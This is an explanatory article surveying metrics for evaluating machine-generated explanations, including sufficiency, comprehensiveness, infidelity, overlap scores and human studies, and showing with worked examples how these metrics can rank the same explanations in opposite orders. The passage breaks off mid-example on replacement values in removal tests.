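# When metrics for machine-generated explanations contradict one another

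## What explanation metrics measure and how two of them can disagree

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain why a model gave a particular output. The need arose with neural networks. The people who run them can inspect all of their arithmetic, but there is far too much of it to follow, so a bank can have every number behind a refused loan and still not know why the model refused it. Researchers have developed many explanation methods, which often give different explanations of the same decision. Someone then has to judge which explanation is better without a correct one to compare them against, because the model's actual reasoning is unknown.

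Researchers mostly calculate proxy metrics, which are automatic scores that stand in for qualities of explanations that are hard to measure directly. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 relevant publications and sorted the metrics in them into 41 groups. Even metrics with the same stated aim can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and such a conflict needs careful interpretation.

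### Four forms of explanation

Take a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative, and suppose it labels "The plot drags but the acting is superb" positive.

A feature attribution scores each input feature by its importance to the output. Here the features are words, and "superb" might get +0.6, "drags" −0.3 and "the" close to zero. (For a photograph, the features are pixels, and the scores usually appear as a heat map.) A rationale selects part of the input as the basis of the output, such as "the acting is superb", without scoring it. Keeping only the few highest-scoring words turns an attribution into a rationale, and several of the metrics below depend on that conversion.

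A counterfactual explanation shows a changed input for which the model would have decided differently. For example, replacing "superb" with "wooden" makes the label negative. A free-text explanation consists of ordinary sentences, such as "The reviewer complains about the plot but praises the acting more strongly." Language models can write free text about their own answers, and their chain of thought, the reasoning text they write before answering, is also free text. Free text is hard to test because its sentences are not part of the input, so they can't be checked by deleting them from it.

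Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) list a few other forms of explanation in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, such as pointing to the most similar training examples, but most of the dispute over metrics concerns the four above.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation can be good in different ways. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drives the model's output; some papers call this correctness or fidelity. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, whether or not it is true of the model. Usefulness is how much it helps a person with a task, such as predicting the model's output or deciding a case.

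Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers were dangerously conflating plausibility with faithfulness. To show how the two can differ, they describe a system with a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by people. The generator gets better at producing what a person would have written, but nothing in its training ties the text to the model's actual decision. If a judge were given such an explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, the judge would mistake the text for the model's reasoning, and a more convincing text would make the mistake worse. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations of language models, repeats the warning for current systems, whose fluent, persuasive text can fail to reflect the computations that produced the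 answer.

In the opposite case, an explanation is faithful but implausible because the model relies on the wrong features. If a bird classifier uses the sky behind the bird, a faithful heat-map highlights the sky and looks wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a viewer who sees that heat-map cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault.

Usefulness seems as though it ought to settle the matter, because an explanation that helps people surely tells them something true. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show that this does not follow. When the model's output is correct, the system highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users find the first sort of highlighting more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong, and their results improve. Yet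 every highlight is random, and the explanations are false by design. (A real system would have to know when the model was wrong in order to do this exactly, but any correlation between nice-looking explanations and correct outputs has some of the same effect.)

Faithfulness does not guarantee usefulness either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people explanations whose correctness they had fixed in advance. Even among participants who saw fully correct explanations, only some could predict the simulated AI's decisions well above chance. In a more everyday example from Schlegel and colleagues, a person may find an explanation of why a post is misleading both plausible and faithful, and still share the post.

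So a high value on one of these qualities implies nothing about the other two. The qualities may well rise together in a particular setting, but someone has to show that they do in that setting.

### Three levels of evaluation, and why most papers use the cheapest

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations, and the researcher counts errors. In human-grounded evaluation, the task is simple enough for lay volunteers. One such task is forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In functionally-grounded evaluation, a computer calculates a proxy metric without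 human participants.

Most papers with any systematic evaluation stop at this last level. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of papers from 2014 to 2020, found that 58% used quantitative metrics, 22% ran a user study, and a third offered only anecdotal examples. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, so about one paper in twenty had an application-grounded evaluation. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that explainability research needs firmer foundations, reports that 56% of surveyed papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. That survey left out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common.

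*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) gives a much lower figure. Suh and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainability in a database and confirmed a human study in 128 of them, or 0.7%. But they read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", so they missed papers that described their human studies in other words. They reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. That is a fair point, but the review's 22%, which comes from a different selection of papers, implies an error of about thirtyfold. A better guess for the main research venues seems to be between a tenth and a fifth.

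The difficulty of running experiments with people explains a good part of this. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention that such experiments take time and money and require ethics approval. Schlegel and colleagues add that benchmarks became popular because they are automatic and repeatable, whereas researchers have to redo a human evaluation for every new method.

There is also a good reason to leave people out of an evaluation, though it applies only to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If they are right, human ratings measure plausibility however the researcher words the question, and leaving people out is the right choice. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functionally-grounded evaluation was most appropriate after experiments with people had validated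 the kind of model or constraint at issue, or when a method was immature or such experiments would be unethical. The two positions are compatible as long as researchers are clear about what they are claiming. A better faithfulness score does not by itself show that users will understand the model better.

Adding human participants also helps little if they are asked the wrong question. Suh and colleagues found many studies that more or less asked participants whether the output was explainable, yes or no. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) object to the common practice of comparing a new method with no explanation at all, because they think almost any explanation raises satisfaction, whatever its quality.

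### Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity

Let $x$ be the input and $s(x)$ the score, usually a probability, that the model gives to the class it predicted for $x$. That class stays fixed when the input changes. Let $R$ be a rationale, $x^{R}$ the input with only the rationale kept, and $x^{\setminus R}$ the input with the rationale removed.

The two best-known metrics for rationales come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer:

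$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Both metrics measure how far the model's score falls. A smaller fall is better for sufficiency, because the model should be nearly as confident with the rationale alone if those words are enough to support the prediction. For comprehensiveness a larger fall is better, since removing the words that mattered should make the model less confident. Either number can be negative, which means that the model became more confident after losing part of its input. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words as rationales and average the results over these lengths.

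Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, needs no such cut-off because it uses the attribution's numbers directly. Let $\phi$ be the list of importance scores and $I$ a random change to the input:

$$\text{infidelity}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi - \left[s(x) - s(x - I)\right]\right)^{2}\right]$$

The product $I^{\top}\phi$ is the drop in the model's score that the attribution predicts for the change, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared difference between them, so zero is perfect.

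The formula doesn't specify which changes to average over. Yeh and colleagues prove that tiny changes to one feature at a time make the plain gradient (the rate at which the model's score changes with each feature) the best possible explanation. Setting single features to zero makes a different method optimal. With a certain random choice of feature subsets, the optimal explanation is the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could be added. In the last two cases, the result holds after multiplying the explanation's scores by the input. A researcher who chooses the changes therefore partly determines which method is optimal. Yeh and colleagues also warn that infidelity may not capture everything one wants from an explanation.

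### A reversal worked by hand

Take an input of three words, A, B and C, and compare two rationales, one consisting of A and the other of C. Suppose the model gives these scores:

| What the model reads | Score |
|---|---|
| A B C (the whole input) | 0.90 |
| A alone | 0.60 |
| C alone | 0.20 |
| B C (A removed) | 0.85 |
| A B (C removed) | 0.65 |

Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 for A and 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 for C. Smaller is better, so A ranks above C on sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 for A and 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 for C. Larger is better, so C ranks above A on comprehensiveness. The two metrics rank the same pair in opposite orders, which is called a rank reversal.

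The numbers are invented but plausible. A, B and C could be the words "superb", "never" and "dull" in a review, with the score as the probability that the review is positive. "Superb" sounds positive by itself, but removing it changes little because "never dull" makes the same point. Removing "dull" lowers the score, even though the word sounds negative by itself, because "never" then has nothing to negate. Which word is the reason for the positive label depends on whether a rationale is meant to be sufficient for the output or necessary for it, and the word "rationale" could mean either.

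Infidelity can also be computed for this example by coding each word as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and letting the random change remove either A or C with equal probability. An attribution that gives A 0.60 and C 0.20, the scores the two words earn alone, has an infidelity of ½ × [(0.60 − 0.05)² + (0.20 − 0.25)²] = 0.1525. One that gives A 0.05 and C 0.25 has an infidelity of zero. The attribution that ranks C first therefore does better on infidelity, as it would on comprehensiveness, but only because this version of infidelity also removes single words.

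With a fourth feature, all three metrics can disagree with one another. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a model whose score on the full input is 20 and compare three attributions. Dividing the scores by 20 allows them to be read as probabilities and leaves the rankings unchanged. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two highest-scoring features of each attribution, while infidelity removes one feature at a time.

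| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different explanation highest. Shanklin and colleagues chose a model whose score never falls when a feature is added, so erratic model behaviour cannot explain the conflict.

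Reversals also occur in real data, although they need careful interpretation. DeYoung and colleagues used the seven ERASER datasets to score three attribution methods: attention (the weights a network places on words when it combines them), gradients, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input. On the film reviews, gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness, 0.142 to 0.129, but attention beat gradients on sufficiency, 0.097 to 0.112 (lower is better). The same reversal occurs on five of the seven datasets.

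These disagreements are less serious than they sound, because the two methods were often hard to tell apart on sufficiency. The sufficiency gaps in those five cases run from 0.009 to 0.015, and the film-review test set has only 200 reviews, so some of the disagreement could easily be noise. On FEVER, a dataset of factual claims, attention's sufficiency of 0.122 equals the value for words in random order. The metrics also mostly agreed on the best method, with LIME first on both in six of the seven datasets.

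### Three kinds of contradiction

A conflict between two metrics, like those above, does not show that either metric is broken. In the three-word example, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores both follow from their formulas. Results can also contradict each other in other ways.

A metric can also disagree with results from human participants. Participants may rate highly an explanation that the metric scores as poor, or the explanations with the best scores may fail to help anyone predict the model's behavior. Ratings measure plausibility, and prediction performance measures usefulness. As Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights show, neither is evidence about faithfulness, so such a conflict does not show that the metric fails to measure it. The conflict does refute the assumption that raising the metric will benefit users, which is often the reason for having the metric.

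The third possibility is that a metric conflicts with a known truth. The researcher sets up a case where the right explanation is known beforehand, then checks whether the metric scores it above a wrong one. The share of such pairs that a metric gets right is its diagnosticity. Only this kind of test can show conclusively that a faithfulness metric is wrong. However, the setup is artificial, and sometimes the truth is less certain than it looks. A researcher can plant a telltale feature in the training data, but Baer and colleagues note that high accuracy does not prove that the trained model relies on it. They avoided the problem by simulating the classifier as well as the data.

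### Reading a rank correlation and Cohen's kappa

Studies of these conflicts usually report agreement as a rank correlation, a single number that compares two orderings of the same items. It is +1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Spearman's version uses the items' positions. Kendall's version is the share of item pairs that the two metrics order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. In the four-feature example, sufficiency and comprehensiveness agree on two of the three pairs, so Kendall's correlation is 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. Infidelity and comprehensiveness agree on none, which gives −1.

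Two metrics can be positively correlated and still rank different items first, as with the correlation of 0.33. The correlation also means little when there are few items. Three items have only six possible orders, so two unrelated metrics will agree perfectly one time in six.

Cohen's kappa compares two judges, human or automatic, who sort items into categories, and it corrects for the agreement that luck alone would produce:

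$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two judges each label 80 of 100 explanations faithful, and they agree on 84 of the 100. Chance alone would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.84. For the annotators who marked supporting text in ERASER, kappa ranges from 0.62 to 0.85 across the six datasets with a reported value, which DeYoung and colleagues describe as substantial agreement or better. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, so the same value on two datasets can reflect different amounts of agreement.

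## Human-written explanations as the standard of comparison

A common way to score a machine-generated explanation is to compare it with one from a person. Annotators write or mark an explanation for each input once, and a computer can then score any number of methods by how closely their explanations match the human ones. This treats the human explanation as the right answer, and researchers have disputed for years whether that is justified.

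In their 2022 position paper, Schlegel and colleagues wrote of "contradictory findings" about proxy metrics and cited two studies. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured the sufficiency and comprehensiveness of human rationales and found that many scored poorly. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, gave people three tasks and found that the best explanation method depended on the task.

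The objection to human explanations as a standard slightly predates Carton and colleagues' result. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) built a benchmark from users' annotations of images and texts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni replied that the explanation method does not always cause a mismatch with such annotations, because the model may be inaccurate or may reason differently from people. For example, a faithful explanation of the bird classifier would highlight the sky, which the classifier relies on, and so would not match a person's annotation of the bird.

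### Why human rationales score badly

Carton and colleagues tested human rationales from six datasets on four kinds of model, from logistic regression to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. The datasets cover film sentiment, personal attacks in Wikipedia comments, reading comprehension, fact checking and textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another).

Sometimes a human rationale scores poorly because the annotator left out part of the evidence. In a fact-checking example about the release date of the album *No Way Out*, the annotator marked the sentence with the date but not the one with the title, so the rationale does not identify the album. When RoBERTa read only the rationale, its score fell by 0.995. (Carton and colleagues report one minus the fall, here 0.005, so that higher is better.) In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one.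 Removing the marked insult lowered the model's score by only 0.001, because the other insult was still there.

In other cases, a good rationale scores badly because of a problem with the model. For the sentences "A man sits on a couch" and "The man is laying down on the couch", the annotator marked "sits" and "laying", the two words that contradict each other. The model's score fell by 0.998 when it was given only those words and by 0.999 when they were removed, so the rationale is nearly perfect on comprehensiveness but close to the worst possible on sufficiency. Carton and colleagues attribute the poor sufficiency to a rule that the model had not learned.

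The scores for human rationales also depend heavily on the model used. In five of the six datasets, human rationales had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or a random forest, although RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four models. They had better comprehensiveness with RoBERTa, at about 0.3 to 0.5, while the older models' values were very low. This is probably because the older models' prediction scores change little whichever words are removed, and a small drop counts as good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness. Someone comparing explanation methods across models could easily mistake this effect for a difference between the methods.

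Even a single model's scores can change during training. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the training data, but both metrics kept changing in later passes and were not always at their best when accuracy was highest. Most of the changes were modest, though Carton and colleagues think they could decide a close comparison between two methods.

These results show that closeness to a human rationale is not interchangeable with sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They don't show that the two metrics are bad measures of faithfulness, because annotators mark the evidence for the correct label, whereas the metrics concern the label that the model predicted. Those labels can differ when the model is wrong.

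### Correcting for what the model says about an empty text

Some of the odd scores come from the model's bias towards one class. The Wikipedia comment "makes sense. have a good one" contains no attack, so the annotator marked nothing. When the model received only this empty rationale, its score for "no attack" fell by just 0.029. The rationale therefore has excellent sufficiency even though it contains no information, because the model predicts "no attack" by default.

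Carton and colleagues correct for this with what they call the null difference, the fall in the model's score when it reads an empty text $\varnothing$ in place of the input. In the notation used above, their normalised metrics simplify to:

$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{s(x) - s(x^{R})}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

$$\text{normalised comprehensiveness} = \frac{s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})}{s(x) - s(\varnothing)}$$

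They count any rise in the model's score as a fall of zero and limit the results to between 0 and 1, and higher is now better for both. Suppose a model's score falls from 0.90 to 0.75 when it reads only the rationale. If the model gives an empty text 0.30, the null difference is 0.60 and the normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 0.75. If it gives an empty text 0.70, the null difference is 0.20 and the normalised sufficiency is 0.25, because the rationale recovers a quarter of what the model gained from reading the text. The empty rationale in the Wikipedia example gets zero.

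The correction resolved only some of the puzzles. Rationales for "no attack" dropped from apparently good sufficiency to barely better than nothing. Comprehensiveness had looked much better for refuted claims than for supported ones in FEVER, the fact-checking dataset, and most of that gap disappeared. Similar gaps between classes remained in the film reviews and in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, so the model's default answer cannot explain those.

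Normalisation also doesn't solve a more basic problem. A model trained on complete texts may behave strangely when given fragments. Carton and colleagues therefore measured accuracy as well as confidence, and trained further models on rationales alone. In four of the six datasets, a model given only rationales was more accurate than one given full texts. On MultiRC, sufficiency was far from perfect, because the ordinary model's confidence in its original predictions fell by an average of 0.15 when it was given only the rationales, yet its accuracy rose. A rationale can therefore score as insufficient and still contain what the model needs.

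### Nine methods and three human tasks

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested, without using human rationales, whether explanations help people perform tasks. They used a small neural network that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and research abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics. Nine methods, including two random baselines, picked out words or short phrases as evidence for each prediction.

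In the task on revealing model behaviour, participants saw a text with the evidence from two models highlighted, one well trained and one poor, and chose the more reasonable model. In the task on justifying predictions, they saw only three pieces of evidence from a confident prediction and guessed the class. This is a hard version of forward simulation, since participants never saw the text. In the task on uncertain predictions, they saw evidence for and against an uncertain prediction, along with the model's probabilities, and guessed the true class.

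A confident correct answer earned the method 1 point and an unconfident one 0.5, with the same amounts negative for wrong answers. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of them misclassified. The average scores for four of the methods were:

| Method | Reveal the poor model (reviews / abstracts) | Justify a prediction (reviews / abstracts) | Resolve an uncertain case (reviews / abstracts) |
|---|---|---|---|
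| LIME, words | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |

LIME was clearly the best method for justifying predictions. On uncertain cases, it did no better than chance, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output back through the network to the words, did best on the abstracts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME finds convincing evidence on both sides, so a person stays undecided when the model is undecided.

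The change in which method scored best deserves less weight than LIME's large lead on the justification task, because only one person answered each question about the abstracts and most scores on the other tasks are close to zero. On the reviews, no method was significantly better than random at revealing the poor model. The safer conclusion is that good performance on one task did not carry over to the others.

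Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni calculated no proxy metrics, so it is also a stretch to call this a contradiction of such metrics, as Schlegel and colleagues did. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni mention that LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, had done very well on proxy tasks in other papers. In their own justification task, LRP on single words scored 0.13 on the reviews, about the same as random phrases. This suggests a contradiction, but the earlier results came from other experiments. There is also some agreement, since LIME did best at justification and led on sufficiency and comprehensiveness in most of the ERASER datasets. A proper test would score the same explanations on both the justification task and proxy metrics.

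### Word overlap and learned similarity

Researchers who study free-text explanations rely even more on human references, because they cannot use deletion tests. They borrowed their scores from machine translation and summarisation, where a program compares a generated text with one written by a person.

The older scores count shared words. BLEU counts the words and short word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the reference. ROUGE uses similar counts, and METEOR matches the two texts word by word. Suppose the reference for the film review from the previous section is "The reviewer praises the acting". The generated explanation "The reviewer praises the plot" is false, but it shares four of its five words and three of its four word pairs with the reference. "She liked the performances" is correct and shares only "the". Schlegel and colleagues describe both kinds of scoring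 error, and add that for some generated explanations a program that copies the input can outscore a system built for the task.

Newer scores use a language model to compare meanings. BERTScore turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, then matches words across the two texts by how similar their numbers are. This lets it treat "performances" as close to "acting". BLEURT is a language model that its developers trained to imitate human judgements of a text, given the reference. Both should rate a correct paraphrase higher than older scores do, but they may also give a high rating to the false explanation, which differs from the reference in one word.

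Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, compared automatic metrics with human ratings. They showed 85 people three Bayesian networks, diagrams of how events affect one another's probability, and asked them to explain the diagrams in words. In one, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Other participants, 56 after screening, rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. BERTScore and BLEURT correlated better with these ratings than BLEU and ROUGE.

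Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* that even the best of the 11 scores Clinciu and colleagues tried had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.39 with human ratings. The two human ratings correlated with each other at 0.82, though the raters' general impression of each text could account for some of that.

Raters disagreed a lot, which limits how closely any metric can correlate with their ratings. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, even after Clinciu and colleagues had dropped the most contested explanations, leaving 142. By a rough calculation, a perfect metric could still reach a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the average of three such ratings, so noisy raters can't account for most of the shortfall.

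The explanations in this study came from people describing diagrams, so the figures may not carry over to models that explain their own predictions. However, other studies also found limited agreement between automatic scores and human ratings. Schuff and colleagues cite a study by Kayser and colleagues of explanations for questions about images, where the best of ten scores reached an average correlation of 0.29. An earlier paper by Schuff and others, *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021), adopted BLEURT because of the results of Clinciu and colleagues. In that paper, models built on language models had higher BLEU and BLEURT scores, but people's ratings did not reflect even large differences in the automatic scores. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) recommended that all work on free-text explanations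 include at least a small human evaluation.

### Fifteen question-answering systems on two leaderboards

Schuff and colleagues tested systems that researchers had built to score well against human references. The systems came from the public leaderboard of HotpotQA, a dataset that pairs each question with passages from ten Wikipedia articles. A system has to answer the question and, as its explanation, select the sentences that support its answer.

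The leaderboard scores this selection by F1, which combines precision (the share of selected sentences that are in the human reference) and recall (the share of reference sentences that the system selected):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the reference has two sentences and a system selects both plus an irrelevant one, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The official ranking uses joint-F1, which computes F1 for the answer and the explanation together.

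Schuff and colleagues took ten real systems and built five more from the reference data, including one that paired correct answers with random sentences. They recruited 75 people, five per system, and each rated 25 predictions. Participants judged whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide that (utility), and whether it helped them understand how the system reached its answer (consistency). They also rated the system's usability and the mental effort it took, and the researchers timed them. Most of the Kendall correlations between these measures and the automatic scores were below 0.5.

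Ranking systems by several measures requires some way to combine the measures. Averaging would require deciding how many points of usability a minute of someone's time is worth. Schuff and colleagues avoided this with Pareto fronts. A system is on the first front if no other system is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose three systems score 9 and 2, 5 and 6, and 4 and 5 on two measures. The first two are each better than the other on one measure, so they share the first front. The third scores lower on both measures than the system with 5 and 6, so it goes on the second front. To find each later front, one removes the systems already placed and repeats the comparison among the rest.

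Schuff and colleagues drew up one such leaderboard from the automatic scores, which had seven fronts, and another from the human measures, which had three. Seven of the 15 systems show the main differences:

| System (official rank) | Joint-F1 | Usability (out of 100) | Utility (1 to 7) | Automatic front | Human front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers and explanations | 1.00 | 83.3 | 6.2 | 1 | 1 |
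| FE2H on ALBERT (3) | 0.77 | 97.5 | 6.2 | 2 | 1 |
| HGN (35) | 0.71 | 90.0 | 6.3 | 3 | 1 |
| IRC (63) | 0.59 | 83.3 | 6.3 | 3 | 1 |
| Reference answers, all sentences | 0.12 | 85.8 | 5.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Random answers, reference explanations | 0.02 | 20.8 | 5.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Reference answers, random explanations | 0.00 | 15.8 | 2.4 | 3 | 3 |

The references are alone on the first front for the automatic scores, as expected, because most of those scores measure closeness to the references. On the human measures, they share the first front with seven other systems, and eight of the 14 other systems have higher usability. One of those eight shows people every sentence of all ten passages, about 41 sentences on average, while the reference has two or three.

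IRC, 63rd on the official leaderboard, is also on the first human front. This is the study's most striking result, but it is weaker than it looks. In the published averages, which are given to one decimal place, HGN beats IRC on five of the six human measures and ties with it on utility. IRC must therefore owe its place to a utility lead of less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale, based on five raters. Part of its rise also comes from the Pareto method rather than the human ratings, because the method already puts IRC on the third automatic front, ahead of systems officially ranked 47th and 48th.

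The first human front also includes a system that gives random answers, which is another reason for caution. It apparently ranks there because people could dismiss its answers quickly and with little effort. Schuff and colleagues warn that using many measures to compare few systems can place every system on a single front, and six measures for 15 systems seems close to that situation.

The ratings are more informative than the fronts. With the reference answers held fixed, random explanations lowered utility from 6.2 to 2.4, so people easily noticed when an explanation had nothing to do with the question. Most of the real systems differed little: FE2H, HGN and IRC were within 0.1 of each other in utility, though their joint-F1 ranged from 0.59 to 0.77. Overlap with a reference seems useful for identifying very bad explanations, but a leaderboard is meant to rank good ones, which people in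 this study could barely tell apart.

Schuff and colleagues also found that joint-F1 correlated less with the ratings for more recent systems, and some correlations turned negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. They may be right, but only ten real systems had ratings, and later systems tend to have similar scores, which would weaken the correlation even if no one was optimizing for the metric.

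### Agreement on grammar and little else

Later work has mostly confirmed that overlap scores miss much of what matters in an explanation, and has clarified what they do measure. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) describes a system that rewrites explanations drafted by prompting a language model. BLEU and BERTScore both agreed strongly with human votes on grammar, which is the smallest concern with current language models. They clearly did not agree as well with votes on whether an explanation was concise or said enough to support the answer. People approved of many explanations with low BLEU scores, a problem that BERTScore reduced but did not eliminate.

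*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reports a more serious failure with models that explain answers about images. It used METEOR and BERTScore because earlier research had found that these two correlated best with human judgement. By both scores, the models' explanations were about equally good, but examples showed that one model was adding details found in neither the image nor the statement it was judging. The scores had evidently failed to detect this invented content.

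Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023) tested the references themselves in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* They argue that human explanations should not automatically count as a gold standard, because two correct explanations can have little wording in common. Their example is CoS-E, a dataset of explanations for common-sense questions. When other researchers wrote new explanations for some of its questions, the BLEU score between the new and the original ones was very low. Earlier studies had called the CoS-E explanations noisy, and people preferred those in a rival dataset, ECQA.

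Yao and colleagues measured how much a human explanation helps a model answer the question. Training and testing a language model with the explanations in its input raised accuracy from 0.695 to 0.878 on CoS-E and from 0.572 to 0.989 on ECQA, so even the "noisy" explanations contained something useful. But a model trained without explanations did worse on CoS-E when given them at test time. Yao and colleagues therefore propose a score that adds the gain for a model trained with explanations to the gain for a model trained without them.

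This is a reasonable test of whether an explanation contains relevant information, but a doubtful measure of its quality. The annotators knew the correct answer when they wrote, and an explanation that gives the answer away would score extremely well. An accuracy of 0.989 suggests that many of the explanations gave it away. A high score also does not show that a person would find the explanation helpful.

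Researchers still use overlap scores to estimate how plausible users would find a model's explanations. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024) compared its explanations with human ones using BERTScore and SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) did the same. On ComVE, a dataset about which of two sentences defies common sense, the best SacreBLEU score for one group of models was 10.6 out of 100. The score doesn't show whether those explanations are poor or are good but worded differently from the human ones. It can support a claim that one model's wording is closer to the annotators' than another's, but people would need to read the explanations to judge their plausibility.

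## Ranking feature attribution methods with several faithfulness metrics

Comparing an explanation with a human one cannot show whether the model's explanation is faithful. To rank attribution methods by faithfulness, researchers instead remove the features that an attribution scored highly and measure how the model's output changes. Comprehensiveness removes a whole rationale at once. Most tests of heat maps remove or restore pixels a few at a time, and these tests often rank different attribution methods first.

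### Deletion, insertion and retraining

Suppose a model labels a photograph "dog" and an attribution method has scored every pixel. The deletion test goes as follows:

1. Sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Replace the first few with a neutral value, such as black, and record the model's score for "dog".
3. Repeat with the next few pixels until none are left.
4. Plot the recorded scores and measure the area under the curve.

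In the deletion test, a small area under the confidence curve is good, because removing the pixels the model relied on most should quickly lower its confidence. The insertion test instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good.

Some researchers stop after a fixed number of removals, $L$, and average the falls in the model's score:

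$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\left[s(x) - s(x^{(k)})\right]$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ removals. A higher result is better when the most relevant pixels are removed first. Researchers also remove the least relevant pixels first, in which case a lower result is better, because losing unimportant pixels should change the model's output little. A related metric removes one pixel at a time, restores it before removing the next, and correlates the pixels' attribution scores with the resulting drops in the output.

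Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR), which changes the model as well as the images. As *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) describes it, a researcher makes a heat map for every training image, erases the highest-scoring pixels from each, and trains a new model with the same structure and starting weights on the damaged images. If the attribution method found the pixels that matter, the new model should be much less accurate than the original.

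Retraining takes a lot of compute. ROAR also gives only one result per attribution method, so it cannot show whether a particular heat map is faithful. The new model may also learn to use pixels that the original ignored. ROAR therefore measures where the useful information is in the images, which is not quite the same as what the original model relied on.

### What takes a removed feature's place

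Every removal test has to replace what it removes, because a model that takes 1,000 pixels as input cannot run on 999. The choice of replacement can reverse the result. Suppose a model's score is 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 3, so the score is 5.

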